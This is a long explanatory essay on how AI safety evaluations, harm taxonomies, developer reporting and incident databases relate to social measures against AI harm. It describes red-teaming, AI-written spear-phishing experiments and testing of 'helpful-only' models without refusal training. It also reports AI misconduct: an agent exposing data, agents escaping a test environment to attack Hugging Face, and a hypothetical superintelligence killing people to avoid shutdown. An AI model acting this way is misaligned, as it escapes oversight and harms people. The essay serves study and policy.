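# How technical evaluation of AI relates to the social measures that reduce its harms

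## What an AI evaluation measures and how a capability becomes a harm

AI evaluation is the systematic testing of an AI model or system, or of its effects on people and institutions. Developers evaluate a model while they build it and again before they release it. Government institutes, academics and specialist firms also run evaluations, sometimes on models already in public use. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests in decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts.

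A test does not reduce harm by itself. If a laboratory finds that a model can write convincing fraud emails, the finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests, a company can prepare its staff for the emails, and a legislature can set penalties for sending them, but they may also do nothing. The practical question about any evaluation is therefore who must do what with its result, and whether the result gives them enough information to do it.

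### Kinds of test

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, breaks a directed test into steps. The tester picks a target, such as bias, and chooses something to count, such as how often a model pairs certain jobs with one gender. The tester then takes the measurement and judges whether the result is good enough. Turning bias into a count can go wrong in ways that don't show in the final score. For example, the paper mentions a test of harmful stereotyping whose word pairs included "Norwegian" and "salmon". The final step is a value judgement, however exact the measurement is.

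A benchmark gives different models the same fixed set of tasks and scores them by the same rule. Evaluators use the WMDP benchmark, for instance, to check how well a chatbot can supply information about biology and chemistry, according to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In red-teaming, people or automated programs act as adversaries and search, without a fixed script, for inputs that make the system misbehave. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) had testers try to make a chatbot reveal the endings of television series, a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information.

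An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI. CSET describes a January 2024 RAND study on planning biological attacks, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model of that time. A field study looks at what people do with a system in realistic conditions. For example, NIST had people use a chatbot to plan meals around their own dietary restrictions and then say how likely they were to cook those meals.

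An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone other than the developer or deployer, though Bengio and colleagues also use the word for internal reviews. Audits can draw on test results, but they also examine the organisation, including its documents and chain of command. For example, an outside firm that checks whether a company ran every test it committed to in its safety policy is conducting an audit, even if the firm runs no tests of its own.

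These methods can give different results for the same product. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations at three levels. Under NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing was meant to confirm claimed capabilities, red-teaming to stress the application, and field testing to see how people engage with it in regular use. The pilot scored applications from 0 to 10 for the risk of invalid or unreliable output, with higher scores meaning more risk. One meal planner scored 6.30 on a script of prepared prompts, 3.39 under red-teaming and 2.80 in field testing. A television application's scores rose instead, from 2.29 on the script to 3.55 under red-teaming and 4.29 in field testing.

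NIST offers these figures as examples and warns against comparing one application with another, so they support only limited conclusions. Within each application, though, the script and the field test produced quite different results. The prompts may explain part of the gap. The meal planner's script included one request for hamburgers and hot dogs for a coeliac patient and another for the same dishes as raw as possible, which are perhaps not typical requests.

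### Models and systems, risks and incidents

A model is the trained network. A system is the model plus its tools, interface, setting and safeguards, which are the measures inside the model or service that prevent harmful use or behaviour. The same model can run in a chat service that blocks requests for fraud emails and in a program on a criminal's laptop that blocks nothing, so a test of the chat service can't establish how dangerous the laptop program is. The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it to use in a product, service or office. Often one company does both.

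Harm is damage that has happened to a person, group, institution or the environment. Risk is a possible harm, considered with its likelihood and severity, so a remote chance of catastrophe and a near-certain nuisance can both be worth managing. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. If an AI-written email tricks an employee into revealing a password, that is a harm even if nobody notices, but it becomes an incident only when someone records it and connects it to the AI.

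The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* defines an incident more narrowly, requiring actual harm and calling a potential danger a "hazard". The OECD's list of harms, reproduced by beSpacific, includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Experts and officials deliberated for more than 18 months before settling on these terms, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. The choice of definition affects incident counts, because a phishing attempt that a spam filter catches is a near miss under the broad definition and a hazard under the OECD's.

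### From capability to impact

An AI capability does no damage until it is used. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps by which a capability leads to harm: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive message to a particular person to get a password or file.

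In the example, with a few details added, a developer trains a general-purpose model that can write fluent, persuasive prose (development). The model becomes available through a paid service or as a file anyone can download (diffusion). A criminal uses it to write messages to an arms manufacturer's staff, each including some detail of the recipient's job (use). One employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the company's confidential documents (initial harm). He sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

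The boundaries between steps in the chain are partly a matter of choice. Bernardi and colleagues advise picking one use, harm or impact of interest and arranging the other steps around it. Harm can also occur without anyone intending it. A well-meaning use can carry a worrying chance of accident, and some cases of lost control over AI may involve no user at all.

Each kind of measure acts just before one of the steps. Before development, a company can decline to build a capability, or make a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Before diffusion, it can release the model in stages, offer it only through its own servers, and cut off customers who break the rules. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures capability-modifying because they change which AI exists or who can get it. They call measures that act at later steps adaptation, which changes society's exposure or response but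 leaves the AI and its spread as they are.

Avoidance, the earliest form of adaptation, makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer can make the names and contact details of its staff difficult to find, and the state can threaten phishers with prison. The threat counts as avoidance because it deters people before they commit the crime. Defence tries to stop the emails from working once they arrive. Staff training can help, as can software that flags suspect messages or a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval.

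Remedy applies after the thief has got in. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones. The government can make working for the buyer less attractive to people with the relevant know-how, since stolen plans are often of little use without someone who knows what was never written down. An initial harm can therefore occur and still have very little final impact. Bernardi and colleagues give these examples to illustrate the scheme. How well measures such as staff training work is a separate empirical question.

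### What the tests observe along the way

Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers, by how much of a system's surrounding context each covers. In their misinformation example, a tester at the capability layer checks how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, a researcher checks whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading and on whether the product labels synthetic content. At the systemic impact layer, a researcher studies the effects on public knowledge and trust in shared media, which also depend on factors such as whether a country has working fact-checkers. The layers overlap, and testers can work on all three at once.

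In the phishing case, a capability test shows whether the model can write a convincing phishing message and whether it refuses to. Interaction research shows what people do with the model and how recipients react. NIST designed its field testing with a similar aim, to find out what content people actually encounter and whom it helps or harms. Systemic research would examine fraud across an economy or whether people still trust their email.

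Two studies of phishing emails illustrate how far along the chain from capability to harm a test can go. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants saw three AI-written spear-phishing emails and another saw three real phishing emails from an industry database, in both cases mixed with harmless emails. The researchers asked how suspicious the messages seemed and hid that the study was about AI. They did not measure whether such emails work on the people they target, because doing so would raise ethical concerns.

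*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) measured how often recipients clicked a link in an email. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails produced entirely by AI, and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work. The AI emails were far more effective than the control emails but only as effective as the experts' emails, which would cost far more to produce for a large audience. This is why researchers speak of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and people already pose. Here, the model adds risk by making effective phishing affordable at high volume.

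The study measured clicks and ended before the initial harm in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, which is access to the sensitive documents. Evaluations in other dangerous subjects have the same limit. CSET points out that evaluators of biological risk do not carry out biological attacks, so they have to measure intermediate things, such as whether a model shortens the time someone needs to plan one.

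Setting the layers against the five steps gives roughly this picture:

| Step | What an evaluation can observe | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability layer: the quality of the emails, and how often the model refuses | Abilities and failures that nobody thought to test |
| Diffusion | Systemic layer: surveys of who has taken up AI tools | Private copies of downloadable models |
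| Use | Interaction layer: experiments with volunteers, and a provider's monitoring of its own service | Criminals running a model on their own machines |
| Initial harm | Interaction layer: a mild substitute, such as a click | The break-in itself |
| Impact | Systemic layer: totals, such as losses to fraud | Which model and which theft led to which loss |

No layer of testing covers the break-in, or the path from that particular break-in to the copied weapon. This limit applies to crime more than to testing in general. When the initial harm is a false belief, as with misinformation, a psychologist can produce a small, reversible version in a laboratory and measure it directly. Researchers have to learn about theft or sabotage from reports after the event. Bernardi and colleagues therefore look to incident information for both initial harms and impacts, but they note that AI's role is often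 indirect and diffuse, far more so than tobacco's role in the harm from smoking. A company that discovers a theft, for example, may never learn that a model wrote the email.

### Who can act on a result

Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for capability tests to the developer, who knows the system best. The maker of the application is better placed to study how people interact with it, while governments and other outside bodies are better placed to study systemic effects. Weidinger and Isaac add that no single actor is solely responsible for any layer (*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, 2023). Since most of the tests they found were capability tests, developers tend to hold the richest results.

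A developer can commit in advance to a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it must take a stated measure, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. It is harder to establish whether the developer has set that level sensibly. Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. The developer can also modify the model and restrict access, but it can't train the arms manufacturer's staff or plant decoys on the manufacturer's servers.

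The people who can do those things did not build the model or run the tests. Someone has to tell the manufacturer's security team, early enough and in terms the team can use, that convincing phishing has become cheap to produce. Weidinger and colleagues similarly call for evaluation results in general to reach decision-makers, inside or outside the AI company, before they decide.

Governments are an obvious choice for this work, but many are not yet equipped for it. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), fewer than 40% of the countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for red-teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits as of the end of August 2026. Only around a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which is how anyone would hear about the break-in.

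## How harms are classified and which of them are tested for

Before testing an AI system for harm, someone has to decide which harms to look for. Many testers start from a taxonomy, which is a list of harms or risks sorted into categories. Dozens of these lists exist, and they differ partly because they serve different purposes. A regulator needs categories that can trigger a legal duty, while an engineer needs ones that can be measured before a model's release. Testers usually don't test for harms missing from their list, and many listed harms also go untested.

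### What the main taxonomies are for

The MIT AI Risk Repository compiles risks from other lists. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI Risk Repository*) retrieved more than 17,000 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They then added 31 more that experts had recommended by December 2025. They extracted 1,725 risks from the resulting 74 frameworks.

One aim of classifying harms was to clarify the terms. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or that people are free from government surveillance. A company can fix the leak and mark "privacy" as done in its safety report without having done anything about surveillance.

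Slattery and colleagues classify the risks in two ways. Their causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy groups risks by the kind of damage into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

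Both are useful because the same damage can have different causes. If a chatbot accidentally reveals a patient's medical record, the cause is an AI system and the outcome is unintentional. If a thief manipulates the chatbot into revealing it, the cause is a human and the outcome is intentional. The patient loses the same privacy in both cases, but a measure that stops the thief may not prevent the accident.

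The causal labels don't always fit, however. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they coded under "other" because the source was ambiguous or described an interaction between people and AI. The total of 1,725 counts the risks listed in the frameworks, with a good deal of overlap, so it doesn't show how common or serious any risk is. Risks that arise when several AI systems interact appear in only 7% of the frameworks, which may just mean that few people had thought about them yet.

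AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms, bases its taxonomy of harms on recorded cases. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents the taxonomy, which has nine categories and 69 sub-categories. More than 25 volunteers worked on it. They labelled incidents separately, compared the cases they disagreed on, and rewrote the definitions until the disagreements shrank.

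Abercrombie and colleagues wanted a list of AI harms that journalists, campaigners and the public could use. They argue that people often don't report harms because they know little about the damage AI can do. They chose to focus on near-term and documented harms, so an unprecedented catastrophe has no obvious place on the list.

Solaiman and colleagues (2023) list seven social impacts that testers can often examine before anyone has decided what a model is for. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives them as bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Solaiman and colleagues treat effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, as a separate level. A tester who counts stereotypes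 in a model's answers is working at the first level, and would have to show that those stereotypes contribute to discrimination in society to reach the second.

Policy documents use broader categories, and they don't agree on what "systemic" means. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers unreliable output and loss of control over AI, among other risks. It classes effects on the job market and threats to human autonomy as systemic, according to heise online's news article *AI Safety Report 2026*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models applies the word to four different risks and attaches legal duties to them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists the four risks as cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The systemic layer of testing in Weidinger and colleagues' scheme is broader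 still and can include water use near a data centre. A company that promises to evaluate systemic risk could therefore mean that it will forecast effects on jobs or test a model's knowledge of nerve agents.

### A deepfake fraud under three taxonomies

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) mentions a fraud recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports. The fraudsters used deepfake videos, synthetic videos that imitate real people or events, to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars.

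The MIT taxonomies classify the fraud case fairly well. They label the cause as human, the outcome as intentional and the timing as after deployment. The domain is malicious actors and misuse, and the subdomain is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. But that subdomain also includes AI-assisted plagiarism, so a student who hands in a chatbot's essay would get the same labels as the fraudsters. The labels don't show how much damage was done or who suffered it.

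None of Solaiman and colleagues' seven impacts covers fraud committed with AI-generated video. "Financial costs" refers to the cost of training and running a model. "Sensitive content" covers material such as hate speech and violent or culturally offensive content, which a convincing scam video need not contain. A tester could assess all seven categories without learning whether a video model helps fraudsters. The list omits fraud because it is meant for evaluating the model itself, whereas fraud depends on what somebody does with the model.

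The EU code's closest heading for scams is harmful manipulation. That heading is mainly about what a very capable model might do to a large population, so a scam against a few households would probably be too small to qualify. A thousand such scams might qualify, but only if someone counted them together.

An incident analyst could use CSET's harm framework to describe the harm to the victims. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes how the framework separates tangible from intangible harm and actual from potential harm, and links each harm to an AI system and to whoever suffered it. The fraud would be an actual, tangible harm to particular immigrants. Using more than one taxonomy for a case like this seems sensible, because a fraud investigator and a model tester need different facts.

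### Severity, numbers, reversibility and time

People often divide AI risks into existential risks and social or ethical ones. An existential risk is a possible outcome in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential to thrive. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains that the two are usually distinguished by scope and severity, where severity includes whether civilisation can recover. It cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher who had left Google, said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's about AI ethics, which he considered less existentially serious.

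A single division like this hides many differences between harms, and so does expected cost, which risk analysts sometimes calculate by multiplying the probability of an outcome by its cost. In Kasirzadeh's example, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A one-in-a-million chance of a $5 billion disaster has the same expected cost. Insurance can spread the cost of the bad advice across many patients, but it offers little protection against a disaster that destroys the insurer.

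It is therefore better to use at least four separate scales: how badly each person suffers, how many people suffer, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how long it takes to build up. Weidinger and colleagues give an example that scores high on one scale and low on the others. An AI-generated image led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. The table compares that case with some others, using rough placements.

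| Harm | Severity for each person | Number affected | Reversibility | Time to build up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | Serious | Few in each fraud | Depends on recovering the money | Short |
| False report of an explosion | Small for most | Many | High, since the market fall was brief | Very short |
| Wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error | Severe | Usually one | Partial, since release doesn't give back the lost time | Short |
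| Fewer entry-level creative jobs | Moderate to severe | Possibly many | Possible but slow | Years |
| Pandemic from an engineered pathogen | Up to death | Possibly millions | None for the dead, though society may recover | Months |
| Human extinction | Death | Everyone | None | Disputed |

Harms that are small for each person and build up over years are especially hard to test for. Weidinger and colleagues point out that an effect can be too small to detect in one person's use of a system and still matter across a population. They compare this to the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before there was evidence for it.

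Kasirzadeh's paper is about the disputed entry in the table. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes an existential catastrophe. The standard illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips. The system might kill people without hating them, either to stop them from switching it off or to use their bodies as raw material. Survival and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, including making paperclips.

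On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI-related disruptions build up and interact. For instance, fraud and disinformation erode trust, while cyberattacks and economic shocks weaken other systems that people rely on. Eventually a fairly modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation can't recover. No single AI system has to be powerful enough to cause the collapse.

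Kasirzadeh uses scenarios and systems analysis to argue that the accumulative hypothesis is plausible. She leaves open how to set the critical threshold at which accumulated damage becomes dangerous. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because without a threshold nobody can tell whether a society is close to collapse or in a temporary decline. Societies also repair damage. For example, a wave of fraud can lead banks to improve their checks. The hypothesis requires harms to build up faster than people repair them, and whether they do is an empirical question.

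The two hypotheses require different evaluations. If the main danger is a sudden event, testers should concentrate on what the most capable models can do and whether they behave as intended. If damage accumulates, someone also has to measure the state of institutions repeatedly over many years. Everyday harms such as fraud and bias would then be relevant to catastrophe, so it would be unwise to leave them entirely to one group of experts and extinction to another.

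### Which harms the tests cover

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) reviews more than 200 safety evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and sorts them into six risk areas. Representation and toxicity, which covers stereotypes and abusive content, had 95 evaluations. Three areas had particularly few: malicious use, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

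Even the 95 evaluations covered their area unevenly. Rauh and colleagues found that 23% of them measured bias through associations between occupations and binary gender. Two early benchmarks of this kind, Winogender and WinoBias, are part of the reason. They tested bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Other researchers then used them to test for social bias in general, and some of those who built tests for image models copied the pairing of gender and jobs. As a result, many bias tests do not cover age, religion or disability.

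Most of the evaluations also dealt only with text. In the English-language publications they reviewed, Rauh and colleagues found four evaluations for audio output and none for video. Testers therefore had no published evaluation there to start from if they wanted to check whether a video generator would help with something like the deepfake fraud.

In the Google DeepMind group's count from 2023, 85.6% of evaluations tested capability, 9.1% tested human interaction and 5.3% tested systemic impact. However, Velázquez and colleagues (2024), whose work Rao and colleagues summarise, classified cases from the AI Incident Database and found that most stemmed from the human interaction layer.

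This mismatch is a reason for concern, but it doesn't mean the share of tests should match the share of incidents. A team can run a capability benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, whereas a good experiment with human participants may take months and provide more information than ten benchmarks. The percentages count all evaluations equally, regardless of their quality or the effort they took. They also describe the field before most of today's models existed.

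*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a separate review, reached a similar result for AI more generally. It collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 academic papers and examined how each one relates to a harm. For example, if a bank uses a model to approve loans, a tester can compare approval rates between two groups of applicants. A large difference is only a hazard; the harm is that people in one group don't get the loans they should have got.

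Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, and transparency, privacy and trust made up most of the rest. The model was assessed by 57.3% of measures and its output by 42.6%, with some overlap. Only 25.4% examined how people interact with the output, though this is a much larger share than in the Google DeepMind count, probably because Rismani and colleagues included questionnaires about trust and covered AI of all kinds. They also found little guidance on thresholds. In the loan example, a tester might measure the gap in approval rates precisely and still not know how large a gap should stop the bank from using the model.

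Developers and government institutes do much of the work on biological and chemical danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of company practices, describes tests of whether Anthropic's models could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale biological research. These tests included a creative biology test from SecureBio and short computational tasks from Faculty.ai, both outside organisations. The testers also used "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual training to refuse, because a refusal can hide what a model can do.

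Some government testing also covers everyday effects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers political persuasion and emotional reliance as well as chemistry and biology. It reports that over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Researchers can use that figure to estimate how many people a harmful effect could reach, but it doesn't show harm, since many of those people may have benefited.

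### What developers report

The most detailed account of who reports on social impacts is a study by Reuel and colleagues, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They collected 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They then scored this material on Solaiman and colleagues' seven impacts.

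The scores measure detail on a scale from 0 to 3. A report that doesn't mention an impact gets 0, and a vague remark such as "We check for X" gets 1. A concrete result without much explanation of the method gets 2. A report gets 3 if it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. Most items had one annotator, but two people independently scored 390 items as a check.

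Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, below the level of a vague remark, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap persisted for all seven impacts in a statistical model that accounted for differences between developers, countries and regions.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each impact, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A paper about bias was therefore likely to score well on bias. They included developers' reports because a company had released a model, whether or not it had tested for bias. The gap is real, but it doesn't mean that a typical outside researcher examines all seven impacts thoroughly.

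The scale also doesn't measure the quality of tests, so a company could describe a badly designed test in full and get a 3. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because those deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity. A company with a low score may therefore still have tested carefully whether its model could help with biological weapons.

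Average reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias declined less steadily. Its average fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. With so few models in each quarter, one or two detailed reports can move the average a lot. But comparisons within companies also show a decline. Meta reported on bias in some detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

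To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that build models. One said their company downplayed bias "given the current political climate". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because a chatbot that produces abuse can embarrass the company that sells it. One interviewee said companies often run evaluations only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

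Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, and few people from outside Europe and North America responded. But the environmental figures support the interviewees' account. Developers did publish this information a few years ago, so a lack of methods can't be the whole explanation. That explanation fits privacy and data workers' conditions better, because reliable methods are scarce in those areas.

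Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps in developers' reporting. Anyone with access to a model can ask it thousands of questions and check the answers for stereotypes, but outsiders can't measure the data centre's electricity use or find out how many people labelled the training data, in which countries and for what pay. Only 8.06% of developers' reports covered such labour, and third parties had published almost nothing on it.

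### Model cards, research and recorded incidents

Reuel and colleagues mostly studied well-known developers. Rao and colleagues studied a far larger group, the people who share models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Each model may come with a model card, a document that describes what the model does and its limits.

Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section related to risk, and in 52,983 of those the section was the unedited default template. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with distinct text. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into the MIT domains. Its output matched human annotators' on 90% of 50 sampled cards when extracting risks and on 84% of 50 sampled risks when sorting them.

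They then compared the cards with an earlier version of the MIT repository, which held 967 risks, and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. The table compares the cards with the incidents for six of the seven domains.

| Domain | Share of risk mentions in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
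| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest mismatch is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents, while all malicious use made up 4% of the mentions in model cards. Researchers gave it more attention, and it made up 17% of the risks in the MIT repository. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the risks in the repository but only 4% of the incidents.

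None of these shares reliably shows how much harm occurs. The incident database relies on news reports, which are more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a slow decline in working conditions. Rao and colleagues therefore regard the researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm as forward-looking rather than misplaced. The model-card figures include duplicates, so a paragraph about bias that hundreds of people copied from a popular model counts hundreds of times, and the 44% may partly reflect this copying.

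Even so, the share for malicious use is probably small because developers find it much harder to guess what a stranger will do with their model than to see that it mislabels images or fails on long texts. One card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, fake political speeches or sexual images of real people. Rao and colleagues propose a standard format in which a warning would at least state the situation and context where harm might occur. For the video model, the warning might say that a fraudster could imitate a trusted public figure to sell a fake investment, which would give a tester something specific to try.

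## Which harms are already occurring

Much of the public evidence about harm from AI in use comes from two collections of incidents. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, while the OECD runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor largely with language models. Both have been recording more incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. AI News reported that the OECD's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326.

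These numbers don't measure how dangerous AI has become. Tracing how an event enters each collection helps explain why.

### How an event enters the AI Incident Database

Someone submits a report to the AI Incident Database, which can be a news article, a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out five questions for this decision: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the event, whether harm or near harm followed, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

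A near harm can count as an incident in the database if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, such as a bank employee stopping a victim from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. It usually doesn't count if a built-in safeguard worked, as when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually isn't an incident either, nor is a failure on a benchmark. The database therefore contains little information about how often built-in safeguards succeed.

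Editors of the AI Incident Database record what public sources allege or establish and don't investigate the events themselves, which is why so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". They try to give each event a single number, however many reports it attracts. If a lawsuit follows, they normally attach it to the existing entry. In 2024 the database had over 750 incidents based on more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

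### How an event enters the OECD monitor

The OECD's process starts with Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the next steps. A small language model filters out AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident is relabelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard.

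Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether any of them describes the same event. This process adds articles for up to four days after an event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be listed as a separate event.

This automated method is useful because it is fast. At Meta, an AI agent, a program that can take actions by itself, gave bad advice that exposed sensitive data to employees for about two hours. The OECD's entry on the event, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), is dated 18 March 2026, while the AI Incident Database added the event in May or later. But the method also collects irrelevant articles. Those listed under the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's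 Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) include one about how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measures political bias.

### Why the counts are not rates

The databases can't be used to calculate the rate of harm, which is the number of harms divided by the amount of use that produced them, because they record only some of the harms and don't measure use.

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on press coverage. Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, and that journalists cover only some of the harm that occurs (Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. Harm inside a private organisation, or in the routine work of a public office,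 is easier to miss.

Which incidents get recorded also depends on what the editors choose to research. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026. About a tenth concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake videos around the country's election and then searched local coverage for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. Ranking countries by new entries would therefore make Kosovo's AI problem look unusually severe.

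Incidents can take years to reach the list. Going by the recorded dates, fewer than 60 of the 148 events took place in those three months, and one, a wrongful arrest, dates from June 2021. The number of new entries has risen from 101 in Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 to 108 in the roundup for November to January and 148 in this one, but part of that growth comes from older incidents. The lag also means that recent incidents are missing, and editors will go on adding those from 2026 for years.

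Duplicates are a bigger problem for the OECD's monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The monitor has one entry for the attack dated 4 September, which also covers an unrelated copyright lawsuit. It has another dated 29 September, when a third party sued OpenAI over the attack. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the lawsuit over the attack would be added as another report on the July incident.

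The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also mixes harms with warnings of harm. Its recent hazards include a McKinsey forecast about jobs in 2035 and the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus for investors. The monitor had about 17,048 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were from 16 September 2026, and about 17,991 when they were from 29 September. That is an increase of over 70 a day, although the OECD's methodology page gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD has been reprocessing events from before November 2024, which may explain some of the jump, so the 943 or so added entries can't be assumed to be new harms.

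Even in a perfect list of incidents, each event would count once, however much harm it did. In one entry in the AI Incident Database, a system for reading out graduates' names at an Arizona college skipped or mispronounced some of them. In a case on the OECD monitor, a Taiwanese syndicate used AI voice-changing software in romance scams and took more than NT$900 million from over 20,000 victims.

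According to the OECD's entry, police in London scanned over 500,000 faces in a six-month trial of facial recognition and had one false positive. Because the number of scans is known, a false-alarm rate can be calculated, though it doesn't measure how often the system failed to recognise people it should have. Nobody has equivalent counts of the conversations in which a chatbot could have encouraged self-harm, or of the calls made with cloned voices.

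The OECD divides its count of incidents by the number of AI-related events in the news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends*, a presentation about the monitor, reports that this share has stayed stable while the absolute number of incidents has risen, and the monitor's page now reports that the share has fallen. This is useful evidence against the claim that AI is becoming more harmful each month. But the share depends on how much news there is about AI, not how much AI is used, so many more articles about company valuations would lower it without reducing harm.

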